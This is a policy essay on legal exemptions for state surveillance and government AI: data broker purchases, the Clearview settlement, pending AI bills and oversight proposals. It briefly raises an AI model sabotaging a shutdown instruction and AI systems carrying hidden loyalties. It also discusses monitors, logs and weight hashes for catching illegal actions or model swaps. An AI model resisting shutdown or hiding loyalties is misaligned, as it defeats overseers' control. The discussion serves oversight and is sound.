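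### Buying data instead of getting a court order

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 bars phone and internet companies from giving customer records to the government without a subpoena, a court order or some other listed ground, such as an emergency. But they may give records other than the contents of messages to "any person other than a governmental entity". That includes data brokers, which collect and sell personal information. Because a broker doesn't provide phone or internet service, the Act doesn't stop it from selling the records to the police.

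Location data often reaches agencies by an even simpler route. A weather app records a phone's location and shares it with advertising firms, which sell it to brokers that agencies can buy from. The Act mostly doesn't cover such apps. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court required a warrant before police could demand a week of location records from a phone company, but it didn't consider purchases. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that it didn't think the ruling applied to data it bought. It also said staff had received permission to search American phone locations only five times in two and a half years.

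In June 2023 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence released a declassified report in which a panel of its advisers examined these purchases. The panel thought the data was clearly useful for intelligence, but warned that officials could use phone locations to identify everyone at a protest and that the data could help someone blackmail or stalk people. Its first recommendation was that the agencies find out what they were buying. In 2024 the office published a policy that requires agencies to document and protect sensitive purchases. The policy doesn't require a warrant, and a later director can rewrite it.

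The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported in 2023 that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), Customs and Border Protection and the Secret Service had all broken their own privacy rules when they used phone location data they had bought. One employee had used the data to track coworkers. In January 2024 Senator Ron Wyden published a letter in which the NSA admitted buying records of Americans' internet traffic.

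The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would have barred police and intelligence agencies from buying such records and made them go to a court instead. The House of Representatives passed it 219–199 in April 2024. The Biden administration opposed it, arguing that foreign governments and private companies could still buy the same data. The Senate never voted on it, and the bill died when that Congress ended.

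The administration's argument has some force, because it would be odd to let an advertiser buy data that a detective hunting a kidnapper can't. But a detective, unlike an advertiser, can arrest people, and the law already has an exception for emergencies. A week later, Congress dealt with part of the objection by barring brokers from selling Americans' sensitive data to China and other hostile states, but it left American agencies free to buy that data.

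Supporters have since wanted a purchase ban in any renewal of Section 702, the lapsed foreign surveillance law, but Congress doesn't appear to have passed one by early December 2026. Montana acted on its own in 2025, barring its agencies from buying data that they would otherwise need a warrant or similar order to get. California is trying to reduce the supply of data. Since August 2026, registered brokers have had to honour deletion requests that residents make once, through a state website. Deletion protects residents from every buyer, including the police, but only if they know they can request it.

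Meanwhile, federal buying has grown. *ICE Is Going On A Surveillance Shopping Spree* (Techdirt, 2026) puts ICE's 2025 budget at $28.7 billion, nearly three times the previous year's. In September 2026, ICE awarded Thomson Reuters a $125 million contract for data and analytics, according to *ICE's $125M Thomson Reuters deal adds data layer to identity targeting systems* (Kimery, 2026). *ICE awards contested, controversial surveillance contract to Thomson Reuters* (Wilkinson, 2026) describes the first version of the contract, from six years earlier, as a critical building block of the department's surveillance.

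Using AI to combine such purchases into profiles of everyone is what Anthropic tried to rule out in its contract with the Defense Department.

### The Clearview settlement

A court settlement over face recognition is the closest precedent for keeping a powerful AI tool from the public but not from the state. Clearview AI copied billions of photographs from websites and turned each face into a set of numbers called a faceprint. A customer can upload a picture of a stranger and get other pictures of that person, with links to where they appeared. The ACLU says Clearview offered this service to private companies and wealthy individuals as well as the police.

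In May 2020 the ACLU and several other groups sued Clearview AI under the Illinois biometric law. Some of the groups worked with survivors of sexual assault, who feared that a stalker could find them from a photograph. The parties settled, and on 11 May 2022 a judge signed the Circuit Court of Cook County's *Consent Order of Permanent and Time-Limited Injunctions Against Defendant Clearview AI, Inc* (2022).

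| Customer | May Clearview give it access to the database? |
|---|---|
| Private companies and individuals in the United States | No, permanently, unless Illinois law exempts the sale or the company meets the law's consent rules |
| Private companies in Illinois | No, without exceptions, until May 2027 |
| Illinois state and local agencies | No, until May 2027 |
| State and local agencies elsewhere | Yes |
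| Federal agencies, including those in Illinois | Yes |
| Contractors supporting the permitted agencies | Yes |
| Officials acting outside their official duties | No |

Clearview also agreed to delete its old faceprints, but it could make them again. In the ACLU's *Settlement Agreement & Release*, the company stated that it now operated under the law's exemptions, and the plaintiffs accepted that it would recreate the faceprints or already had. So it could keep a database of nearly everyone by selling only to exempt customers. The order makes no finding on the merits, and the case ended without a court testing the company's claim to be exempt.

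The settlement may have changed Clearview's business very little. Its chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, said in Biometric Update's *Clearview settles biometric data privacy lawsuit with ACLU* that the company's stance on private sales was unchanged and that it provided the database only to government agencies. But a court can now enforce what had been company policy. The groups also won a limit on state use that the law didn't provide. Clearview couldn't use the contractor exemption within Illinois for five years, as an ACLU lawyer pointed out in Engadget's *Clearview AI agrees to limit sales of facial recognition data in the US*.

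Government use kept growing. Ton-That told the BBC in March 2023 that American police had run nearly a million searches, and Clearview put the figure at two million the following year. In September 2025 ICE signed a $3.75 million contract with the company. Techdirt's *clearview* describes a leaked document, obtained by the news site 404 Media, that lists face recognition and phone location data among the tools available throughout the agency.

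Some of this use is easy to defend. The Bureau of Indian Affairs, a federal agency, wanted six Clearview accounts to help find missing people. But it had already been using the system for months when it published the procurement notice, according to *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement* (Kimery, 2026).

The tool also misidentifies people. In November 2022, police in Georgia arrested Randal Reid for thefts in Louisiana, a state he said he had never visited, after Louisiana detectives used Clearview. He spent nearly a week in jail. The Illinois law couldn't have helped him, and the settlement still allowed Louisiana police to buy access to the tool.

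Barring private customers from Clearview was still worth doing, because a stalker with this tool is dangerous whether or not the police have it too. The restriction also prevents a reporter from using Clearview to identify an officer who hides his name, though substitutes exist. Politico reported in 2025 that an activist had named about twenty masked immigration officers with the help of AI and PimEyes, a face-search site open to the public.

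The ban on sales to Illinois police ends on 11 May 2027, while the ban on most private customers has no end date. The plaintiffs also promised not to sue Clearview again over the same practices. They can ask the court to release them from that promise only after the Illinois ban ends, and only if legislators have by then restricted sales to the police.

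## How to write AI rules that bind the state

Most of the exemptions in wiretapping, privacy and AI law come from a few words added to a statute or left out of it. Better drafting could prevent many of these exemptions, or at least make them narrower and easier to challenge.

| Drafting rule | What went wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Name the government and its contractors | Judges presume that "person" leaves out federal agencies |
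| Exempt specific activities, not whole agencies | American rules on federal AI skip every national security system |
| Replace any safeguard the exemption removes | Illinois freed police contractors from data-security duties as well as the consent rule |
| Let an outside body grant exemptions | Agencies' AI officers waive the rules for their own agencies |
| Publish the exemption, its legal basis and how often officials use it | British agencies collected phone records in secret for 17 years |
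| Make the exemption expire | The 1968 wiretap disclaimer lasted until a scandal |
| Ban secret interpretations | The NSA's own lawyers couldn't read the opinion behind the 2001 surveillance |
| Let somebody sue | Americans couldn't prove that a secret programme had spied on them |

### What the clauses should say

An AI law could name the government in one sentence by borrowing the definition of "person" in America's hazardous waste law, which includes each department, agency and instrumentality of the United States, and adding "and anyone acting on its behalf". It should also expressly make agencies liable for fines and damages, because American judges treat the government's immunity from these as a separate question from whether the law applies to it.

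An exemption for intelligence agencies works better if it covers one activity and replaces the safeguard it removes. If a bill "does not apply to intelligence agencies", a spy agency need not test its models or publish the results, although only publication could help an enemy. A better clause would exempt the agency from publishing its safety tests for models it uses in classified work, but still require it to run the tests and send the results to a judge.

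The hazardous waste law also has a good model for regulating a secret site. The president may exempt a federal facility if the "paramount interest of the United States" requires it, for up to a year at a time, and must report each exemption to Congress. In 1994 former workers sued over toxic waste that they said the Air Force had burned in open pits at Area 51, its base near Groom Lake, Nevada. The Environmental Protection Agency inspected the base. In 1995 President Clinton exempted it only from disclosing classified information, so the rules on handling waste still applied. But the president decides whether his own government needs the exemption, and Clinton and his successors kept renewing it.

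Expiry dates need careful wording too. Section 702 lapsed in June 2026, but its transition rule lets collection continue until March 2027. Some delay is reasonable because agents may be in the middle of an investigation. For AI, though, a nine-month delay would outlast most frontier models, so permissions granted under an exemption should end when the exemption does, or within a few weeks.

A ban on secret legal interpretations needs a penalty. Officials missed this year's deadline for publishing the secret court's opinion on Section 702, and the surveillance went on. An AI law could instead bar officials from relying on an interpretation until the government has published it. Officials could still redact operational facts, since the public needs to know only how they interpret the law.

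The right to sue is harder to draft, because federal courts hear only cases brought by people with a concrete injury. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held that Congress can't change this by declaring that a harmless breach is enough. But Congress can give people a right to information, and withholding that information can be an injury. In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), the Court let voters sue for financial details that they argued the law required a lobbying group to disclose. If an AI law required agencies to publish how often they used an exemption, a voter who wanted the figures would have a good argument for suing an agency that didn't publish them. People whom an agency has spied on would still need to be told about it before they could sue over the spying.

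### Three exemptions that Congress ended

The Congressional Accountability Act of 1995 applied eleven workplace and civil rights laws to Congress, including those on overtime, discrimination and safety, and let staff sue in federal court under several of them for the first time. But Congress set up its own office to handle complaints, and required employees to go through confidential counselling and mediation and then wait before suing. In 2017 the office disclosed that it had paid more than $17 million in 264 settlements over twenty years. The settlements covered many kinds of dispute, and the public had known little about them. In 2018, after an outcry over sexual harassment, Congress dropped the compulsory steps, required regular reports on settlements and made members repay the Treasury for harassment they had committed. The 1995 Act gave staff new rights, but it worked poorly for harassment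 victims until the secrecy ended.

The second case began when Ohio sued the Energy Department over pollution from a uranium plant at Fernald. In April 1992, in *Department of Energy v. Ohio*, the Supreme Court held that Congress had not clearly allowed states to fine federal agencies for past breaches of the hazardous waste and clean water laws. Less than six months later, Congress passed the Federal Facility Compliance Act, which allowed fines under the hazardous waste law and added federal agencies to that law's definition of "person".

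States have used this power. In 2014 New Mexico sought more than $54 million from the Energy Department and its contractors after a drum of waste from the Los Alamos laboratory burst underground and leaked radiation. The parties settled for roads, water systems and other projects worth about $74 million. Unlike a federal fine on a federal agency, the settlement cost the federal government money. But the department is still decades from cleaning up its worst sites. Congress also left the clean water law unchanged, so a federal agency can still escape a fine for past water pollution that a company would have to pay.

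The Energy Department ran the nation's nuclear weapons plants and also policed their safety, while a separate commission licensed civilian reactors. After the Chernobyl disaster and a series of problems at American plants, Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988 to inspect the weapons plants from outside the department. The president appoints the board's five members, at most three of them from one party. The board can investigate and recommend changes, and the energy secretary must publicly accept or reject each recommendation.

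The board has no power to fine the department or close a plant, but secretaries have accepted most of its recommendations, and its staff at the main weapons sites write public weekly reports. In 2018 the department issued an order restricting the board's access to staff and information, and Congress did not strengthen the board's legal right of access until the end of 2019. The board is good evidence that outsiders can inspect very secret work without giving away weapon designs. An AI law modeled on it should spell out the right of access from the start.

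### Bills that limit the military's own use

Two Senate bills would limit the Defense Department's use of AI by law, rather than through the contract terms that Anthropic and the department fought over. According to Congress Docket, a website that tracks legislation, Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill, S. 4113, would bar the department from using AI to launch a nuclear weapon, to track people in the United States without an individual legal basis, or to kill with autonomous weapons without appropriate human judgment.

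The secretary of defense could waive the weapons ban for a particular system for up to a year, and could renew the waiver. He would have to certify to Congress that extraordinary circumstances required the waiver and that the system made no more errors than trained human operators. This is much narrower than a blanket exemption for defence, and the ban on domestic tracking has no waiver at all. But the secretary would be waiving the ban for his own department, and could wait up to five days to tell Congress.

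Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026) goes further by listing forbidden activities in detail. She introduced it in the U.S. Senate on 2 June, the day President Trump signed his order on early access. Under the bill, the department couldn't use AI to match an American's identity across databases, map their contacts, give them a threat score or keep a file on them. It also couldn't analyse purchased or leaked data for the primary purpose of getting round other legal protections. The bill makes exceptions for defensive cybersecurity, specific and credible threats to the department, and analysis with the person's consent.

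Under Gillibrand's bill, the secretary would need Congress to pass a joint resolution naming any autonomous weapon outside a short list of exceptions, such as systems that shoot down incoming missiles. A committee that failed to act on the request within 20 days would lose control of it, and any approval would expire after three years. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* observes that much of the debate since the Anthropic dispute has been about which uses to allow. Gillibrand's bill also settles who decides, by giving that power to Congress instead of the department that wants the weapon.

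The bill would cover the NSA, which is part of the department. If the agency wanted to use a model for hacking abroad, an official at under secretary level or higher would first have to approve that category of use in writing. The department would normally have to tell the armed services committees 15 days before the first deployment, or within 48 hours afterwards in extraordinary circumstances.

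Gillibrand's bill has gaps, however. It wouldn't cover the FBI or the immigration agencies. It requires AI suppliers to report security incidents, but leaves unclear whether the ban on profiling Americans applies to a contractor doing the analysis for the department. The approvals and notices go to officials and committees, and the bill doesn't require even a count of them to be published. People the department wrongly profiled wouldn't gain a right to sue.

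### Bills that limit power over companies

Three other proposals deal with when officials may stop a private company's model.

| Proposal | Who can stop a model? | When does a court get involved? | How long does an order last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | After the final order | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | After the order | No limit |
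| Anthropic's draft | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | Before any order | Not reported |

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". Broadly, that means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. The secretary would have to give written reasons, publish final orders and make new findings to renew them. Congress would receive every order within three days.

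The Act's best clause responds to the sudden export controls of June. It would make the Act the only means by which any official, "including the President", could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The developer could sue over any attempt to do so by other means, and a later statute could override the clause only by expressly mentioning it. The 1978 wiretapping law also had an exclusivity clause, but it gave companies no right to enforce it.

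Officials could still avoid the clause by citing a different reason, because it covers only actions based in substantial part on imminent catastrophic risk. The June directive was framed around access by foreign nationals, and a future administration could cite trade or foreign policy. The Center for American Progress wants disclosure, court review and a possible congressional override for any restriction on a model, "regardless of the authority used", which would cover these cases.

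Courts also couldn't review the first, provisional order, except on constitutional claims, until a final order replaced it, which could take 45 days. The June controls lasted 18 days, so a similar order could end without a judge considering the evidence. The secretary wouldn't have to publish a provisional order either.

The FRONTIER Act does little about the government's own models. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government". The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office (2026) lists this exclusion without explaining it. The Act also lets an emergency order apply only to particular categories of people. That is useful when the danger comes from a few customers, and it would have spared most of Anthropic's users in June. But the secretary could also bar the public from a model while letting agencies keep using it, which would give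 unequal access the force of law.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), introduced in the U.S. House by Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require large developers to be able to shut down their systems. After a serious incident, such as a model sabotaging an instruction to shut down, Homeland Security could order the company to act. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Lieu's office, refers to systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", but under the bill the secretary must find that an incident has happened before issuing an order.

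The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider. If he didn't answer within five days, that would count as a refusal. The company could then go to the D.C. Circuit, but the bill doesn't suspend the order in the meantime or make it expire. The bill covers only operators that offer a model to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it. An agency running a model on its own computers earns nothing from it, so the agency wouldn't need an off switch. The simplest improvement would be to cover any operator of a sufficiently powerful model.

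Anthropic's draft, which Politico published on 16 October, is the most protective of companies. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department would have to convince a federal court that a risk was foreseeable and imminent before blocking a model. No other agency or official could suspend one. According to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), the court would decide "without deference" to the department. It would have to weigh the harm of blocking the model, but not the harm of leaving it available.

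Critics said that requiring the government to persuade a court would make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now. They have a point, since a hearing takes time and a downloadable model can spread within hours. Anthropic also has an interest in the requirement, because it lost two products for weeks over a single letter. Still, the requirement would have exposed weak reasons for that letter before customers lost access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes Anthropic's head of federal affairs as saying that the draft doesn't include everything the company wants in law. The company has promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws.

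No reported provision of the draft would restrict the government's own use of a model. The draft grew out of a policy framework in which Anthropic (2026) recommended defining catastrophic risk in line with California's SB 53. SB 53's definition, like the FRONTIER Act's, excludes the federal government's lawful activity.

None of the five proposals would both limit officials' power to withhold a model and restrict officials' own use of it. The bills already introduced will die when this Congress ends in early January 2027, so their sponsors could combine the two aims when they reintroduce the bills. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists that bill as still in committee in September. That month, Semafor described a separate bill from Senators Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune as the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. Its text was not yet public.

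### Rewriting the preview clause

Executive Order 14409 lets developers give the government a covered model for up to 30 days before trusted partners get it, and leaves the conditions on "use" to an unpublished framework. Here is a version that follows the drafting rules:

1. This section binds every federal department and agency, including the intelligence agencies, and any contractor working for one.
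2. A developer may give the government a covered frontier model up to 30 days before releasing it to anyone else. During that time the government may use the model only to test it and to repair its own systems.
3. Testers may switch off safeguards only on a network with no outside connection, and must log what the model does. They must report any flaw they find in other people's software to its maintainer within seven days.
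4. An agency that wants to use the model for another purpose, or to keep a flaw secret, must first persuade a judge with a security clearance that a specific activity requires it. The permission ends with the preview. In an emergency the agency may start at once if it applies within 48 hours. If the judge refuses, it must stop and delete the results.
5. The government must publish its rules for choosing trusted partners. If it admits a political party or campaign, it must offer the same access to that party's opponents on the same day.
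6. Within 30 days of each preview, the government must publish the model's name, the agencies that had access, the number of partners it accepted and refused, and the number of requests the judge granted and refused under this section.
7. No official may rely on an interpretation of this section that the government has not published.
8. The developer, a rejected partner, and anyone who has asked for and not received information due under this section may sue the United States.
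9. This section and every permission under it expire after two years.

The government's biggest loss would be the freedom to use the models in operations. An agency could still have nine previews a year, but it couldn't use the models against foreign networks or domestic critics without a judge's approval. As a result, the government would sometimes miss useful intelligence. The NSA also couldn't keep secret a flaw it found during a preview unless it convinced a judge that secrecy was worth leaving everyone else exposed.

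The White House would lose its private control over who gets early access. It could still refuse an applicant, but would have to follow published rules and might have to defend the refusal in court. The seven-page framework, part of the 60 pages it withheld in October, would become public, apart from any technical secrets. The partners' names could stay secret, with only the totals published.

The government would keep its early look at each model, its secret test questions and the chance to patch its own systems first. It could also buy the model after release like any other customer, but the section wouldn't govern what it did after that. A spy agency that had to wait 30 days would lose little if the public model still had the abilities it wanted. It would lose more if the developer's filters blocked those abilities, and might then ask for a special version by contract. The new clause would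 therefore need to be combined with limits like Gillibrand's.

A president could quickly adopt much of this by amending the order, but he couldn't give judges the new task or let people sue the government for breaking the rules. He could also revoke the amendment just as quickly, so only Congress can make the rules binding on him.

### Secrecy, judges and emergencies

Publishing totals for these programmes would not help enemies, though officials would first object that publishing anything does. They would be right about targets, methods and unpatched flaws. Since the 1968 wiretap law, federal courts have published annual figures on how many criminal wiretaps judges approve and for what kinds of crime, and suspects have kept talking on the phone. The government also publishes an estimate of how many foreigners it targets under Section 702. Very small totals are a problem, because reporting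 a single approved use during a named preview might reveal an operation. The law could let agencies combine several previews or report in ranges, as technology companies already may when they disclose secret government demands for data.

Judges' lack of technical expertise is a better objection, but its force depends on what they have to decide. Deciding whether the NSA has a good reason to use a model against a particular network is much like deciding whether it may tap a phone, which judges have done for decades. Deciding whether an unreleased model could help someone design a pathogen is much harder. The secret surveillance court can appoint technical advisers, which helps, but a wrong forecast in either direction could be disastrous.

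This is a reason to treat the two questions differently. A judge should approve the government's special uses beforehand, because waiting usually does no more than delay an operation. For blocking a dangerous model, the FRONTIER Act's sequence is better than Anthropic's. Officials should be able to act first, but a court should hear the case within days instead of after 45 days. The block should also cover the government's own use, apart from testing and urgent repairs, unless a judge allows more. Officials who had to give up a model themselves would have less reason to exaggerate its dangers and might be slower to withhold it from everyone else.

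The redraft lets an agency start at once and apply within 48 hours, so a court's timetable need not delay the response to an attack. The number of applications should also be manageable. If each of nine previews a year produced 20 requests, there would be 180 applications a year. The surveillance court handled about 1,000 a year over its first three decades, though requests about AI might take longer to judge.

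The greater danger is that the emergency never ends, as with France's yearly renewals of its phone records order. The FRONTIER Act sensibly bars the commerce secretary from issuing a second provisional order against the same conduct unless the facts have materially changed. An AI law could apply the same test to agencies by requiring an official who wants another emergency exemption to show a judge what has changed.

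## Oversight of the state's own AI

Even a well-drafted law can fail if nobody outside the government sees officials breaking it. The 1978 wiretapping law plainly forbade the interceptions that President Bush authorised in 2001, yet they ran for four years before the public heard of them. Several proposed safeguards depend less on how a law is worded. Some would give courts and legislators AI as capable as the president's, or require the president to get Congress's approval before using AI for the riskiest work. Others would protect people who expose abuses, or train the AI to refuse unlawful orders.

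### Equally capable AI for the checks

An inspector general, who investigates a department from within, can't examine its AI systems properly with much weaker tools than the department has. In their 2025 report on coups, Forethought's researchers propose giving different groups access to different AI abilities. They would share skill at political strategy widely, or at least with every political party. Hacking ability would go first to the people who secure critical systems. Several government bodies would oversee weapons design ability, which would not be shared widely. Auditors would get the models that are best at AI research, to help them find hidden loyalties in AI systems.

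In a 2026 article on policy ideas, Forethought proposes giving lawmakers and judges training, custom tools and technical fellows. Forethought also suggests reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress until Congress stopped funding it in 1995.

The executive could defeat this oversight by controlling who gets the models. Officials have been approving customers for restricted models since June 2026, and the customers' names are secret, so the public can't tell whether any court or congressional office is among them. A law could give Congress's auditors and the courts a legal right to use the models. They would still need the government's records, because even the best model can't help a judge review a search she doesn't know about.

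Forethought also wants the armed forces to buy AI from several developers, so that a hidden loyalty in one company's systems couldn't give one person control of the whole army. This fails if the suppliers all use the same developer's AI to design their products. Having more suppliers also makes it matter less when one of them refuses a government, a drawback that Forethought's researchers don't discuss. The Defense Department replaced Anthropic within hours because it had other suppliers.

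### Congress's consent before deployment

Cullen O'Keefe of LawAI, an AI law institute, proposes in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* that some government AI should need approval, much as a cabinet secretary does. The Senate confirms department heads but not clerks, because it has no time to vet every employee and one bad clerk can do only limited harm. If a few AI systems did nearly all of a department's work, their design would matter at least as much as the choice of secretary.

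O'Keefe's second reason is that Congress can't write rules in advance for every choice an AI developer makes. Congress would struggle to define good character in a statute, but senators already judge a nominee's character from his record and his answers to their questions. They could judge a particular AI system in a similar way, from its test results and the limits on its use.

Congress would start by listing "Protected Use Cases", in which federal agencies could not use AI without a specific law allowing it. O'Keefe suggests including criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and domestic military deployments. He compares the ban to the Posse Comitatus Act, which keeps the army out of ordinary policing unless the Constitution or Congress expressly allows it. Congress would approve in advance the use of narrow AI systems that are unlikely to replace many officials, as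 well as the development and testing of new systems.

To deploy any other system for a protected use, the president would send Congress a detailed proposal covering the model, its safeguards, its test results, who could operate it and what they could change later. Congress could demand amendments and would then vote on an ordinary bill permitting only that system. The bill could include an expiry date, or cancel the approval if the agency dropped a safeguard. Officials who deliberately deployed a system without approval, and companies that deliberately helped them, would face civil and criminal penalties.

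The main effect of O'Keefe's plan would be to shift the burden of winning a vote from Congress to the president. To stop something a president is already doing, Congress normally needs two-thirds of both houses to override his veto. Under the plan, the president would need a majority in the House and usually 60 votes in the Senate before he could begin. A simpler version, in which either house could block a system by itself, would be unconstitutional, because the Supreme Court struck down that kind of veto in *INS v. Chadha* (1983).

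O'Keefe admits that Congress is unpopular and gridlocked, and that its dysfunction could weaken the government. As a partial remedy, he proposes a Congressional AI Research Office with its own experts, secure computers and cleared staff. Each party would have its own team, so that members would trust the advice. A frontier model may also be out of date before Congress votes on it, so approvals would have to allow routine upgrades without letting an agency use the system for a riskier purpose.

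A president could get around the ban by keeping a system in "testing" while using its results, or by calling a broad system narrow. If his party controlled Congress, it could attach permission to the annual defence bill, which few members read in full. He could also claim a constitutional power to ignore the ban in secret, as Bush's lawyers did. The penalties might not deter officials much. O'Keefe models them on the Antideficiency Act, which forbids officials to spend money Congress hasn't provided, and the government appears never to have prosecuted anyone under it. Penalties for suppliers might work better, since a company's lawyers could cite them when refusing a contract.

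### Limits inside the model

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) argues that AI agents working for the government should obey core parts of constitutional and criminal law, and refuse orders to break them. The aim is to preserve some of the check that human officials provide when they refuse illegal orders. More than forty scholars discussed the proposal at a LawAI workshop in Cambridge in August 2025, including how little liability can do when the government's own agents break the law. If victims can rarely sue, it matters more that the agent refuses beforehand.

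Someone has to decide what the law means for the AI, and every option has a drawback. An AI that accepted the Justice Department's opinions would have carried out the 2001 interceptions, because the department had approved them. An AI that reached its own conclusions would give its developer, which controls its training, a say in which orders the government could carry out. A more modest rule, which would stop little besides flagrant crimes, would have the AI refuse what a statute or published court ruling clearly forbids and send doubtful cases to a judge before acting.

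O'Keefe concedes that a law-following AI could still exploit loopholes, since using a loophole is legal by definition. If an agency asked it to build files on millions of Americans from purchased data, it might find no law against it. Forethought therefore suggests a separate minimum rule that government AI must not help undermine the constitutional order, but admits that this would be hard to assess.

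Some developers already publish rules of this kind. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude prohibits the model from helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, even if Anthropic asks. But it covers only general-access models, and Anthropic acknowledges training some specialised models that don't fully fit it. These could include the models it builds for governments, which are better placed than ordinary customers to seize that kind of control.

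Forethought proposes showing the full rules for sensitive government AI systems to several outside bodies, publishing a redacted version, and having independent teams test whether the systems follow the rules. Developers would also need to guard versions without safeguards, for example by logging every use and requiring several people to unlock them. Safety testers sometimes need such versions, so a complete ban would make models harder to test.

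An agency might still swap the approved model for another. To detect this, after testing, a developer can compute a hash of the model's weights, the same kind of short code that Anthropic used for unpublished software flaws, and leave copies with several institutions. An inspector can later compute the hash again from the system in use and compare the two, which will reveal any change to the weights. The check would not detect an agency changing the model's instructions or switching off a separate filter.

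### Whistleblowers, logs and investigators

Even when AI models are trained to refuse, governments still need people who can object. An article on Lawfare argues that an independent civil service gives lawmakers the information they need to keep rules on government AI up to date. People who object need a safe way to report abuse. Under a 1998 law, an intelligence employee can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to judge whether it is credible. The agency's head then has a week to pass it to Congress.

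In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence withheld from Congress a complaint about President Trump's phone call with Ukraine's president. Justice Department lawyers had advised him that it didn't meet the legal definition of an urgent concern. The inspector general told Congress that the complaint existed, and it became public within weeks. Trump fired the inspector general the following April. In January 2025 Trump removed about 17 other inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A judge ruled that this was unlawful but did not reinstate them.

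The 2019 complaint reached the public only because the inspector general bypassed his superiors. Forethought wants to let national security employees speak directly to Congress. Leicht would extend whistleblower protection to people at AI developers and defence contractors, who may be the only ones who know that a company has removed a safeguard for a government customer.

As AI replaces officials, fewer people will be able to report misconduct, so oversight would have to rely partly on logs. Forethought proposes that agencies record their use of AI in detail, that the law treat these logs as federal records, and that software automatically report suspicious activity to a court or congressional committee. AI can be easier to audit than people because many models write out their reasoning as they work, though this reasoning doesn't always reflect what drove a decision.

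Suppose an agency's AI takes a million actions a day, of which ten are illegal. If one inspector can check 200 actions a day, checking them all would take 5,000 inspectors. Suppose a second AI flags one action in a thousand and catches eight of the ten. Five inspectors could check the 1,000 flagged actions, though 992 of them would be false alarms. A weaker monitor might catch only two, which is a reason to give inspectors good models. Those models should also come from a different developer, because a monitor built from the same model as the agency's AI could share its blind spots.

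Logging is easy to defeat if the agency keeps the only copy or decides what counts as suspicious. A copy should go to an outside body as the system runs. Foreign spies would want to steal that body's archive, so the logs might need to stay encrypted until an inspector had a reason to open them.

Someone also has to investigate when things go wrong. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI says that voluntary reports from AI companies have proved insufficient, and calls for mandatory reporting with the power to investigate serious incidents. Leicht favors the comparison with the National Transportation Safety Board, which can subpoena evidence about a plane crash but can't regulate airlines. He thinks it would be even better to give independent evaluators the same powers, so that the intelligence agencies aren't the only ones who find out what happened.

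The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is a good model for an AI accident investigator, except that the law excludes crashes of aircraft operated by the armed forces or an intelligence agency. An AI investigator with the same exemption could examine an accident at OpenAI but not one at the NSA. The NTSB is also less independent than it looks, since Trump fired its vice chairman in May 2025.

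### The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board

Congress created the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board on the recommendation of the commission that investigated the September 11 attacks. The board can read classified files. In 2014 it published a critical report on the NSA's bulk collection of phone records, and Congress ended the collection the following year. The board has five seats, and members serve six-year terms after Senate confirmation. It needs three members to conduct official business.

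On 21 January 2025, the day after Trump took office, a White House official emailed Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, two Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, asking them to resign within two days. JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025) recounts that they didn't resign and Trump dismissed them. The chair, also a Democrat, left at about the same time, so only one member remained, the Republican Beth Williams. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, the board could no longer open or close projects, but its staff could continue approved work. The board had previously operated this way for several years.

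The courts have not restored the board. In May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton ruled that the dismissals were unlawful and ordered reinstatement. The law doesn't expressly protect members from removal, but he thought firing them at will was incompatible with an expert, nonpartisan board (*Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body*, Nextgov, 2025). Six weeks later the D.C. Circuit suspended his order (*LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, 2025). The appeal was then on hold until the Supreme Court decided a similar case about the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

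In that case, *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Court ruled 6–3 on 29 June 2026 that the president may fire FTC commissioners at will, and overruled a 1935 precedent. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the president can probably now fire members of dozens of other commissions at will too. LeBlanc and Felten may still have an argument, because the ruling concerned agencies that exercise executive power, such as by regulating companies or suing them, while the oversight board only investigates and advises. The appeal appeared to be undecided in mid-November, when *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) urged the court to side with the members.

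The board has continued to publish reports. In April 2026, weeks before Section 702 was due to expire, its staff issued a report that largely praised the surveillance power and warned that the fall in FBI searches for Americans' information could cause agents to miss threats. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) quotes a critic who called it "a BethCLOB report", a pun on the board's initials. The board's spokesperson replied that the board had adopted the rules for such staff reports in October 2024, when it still had a quorum.

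The staff may be right about the searches, but readers can't tell whether a bipartisan board would have agreed. The report carries the name of an institution that people trusted because its members could disagree in public. A president may gain more by capturing a watchdog than by abolishing it, because a captured watchdog can still vouch for him.

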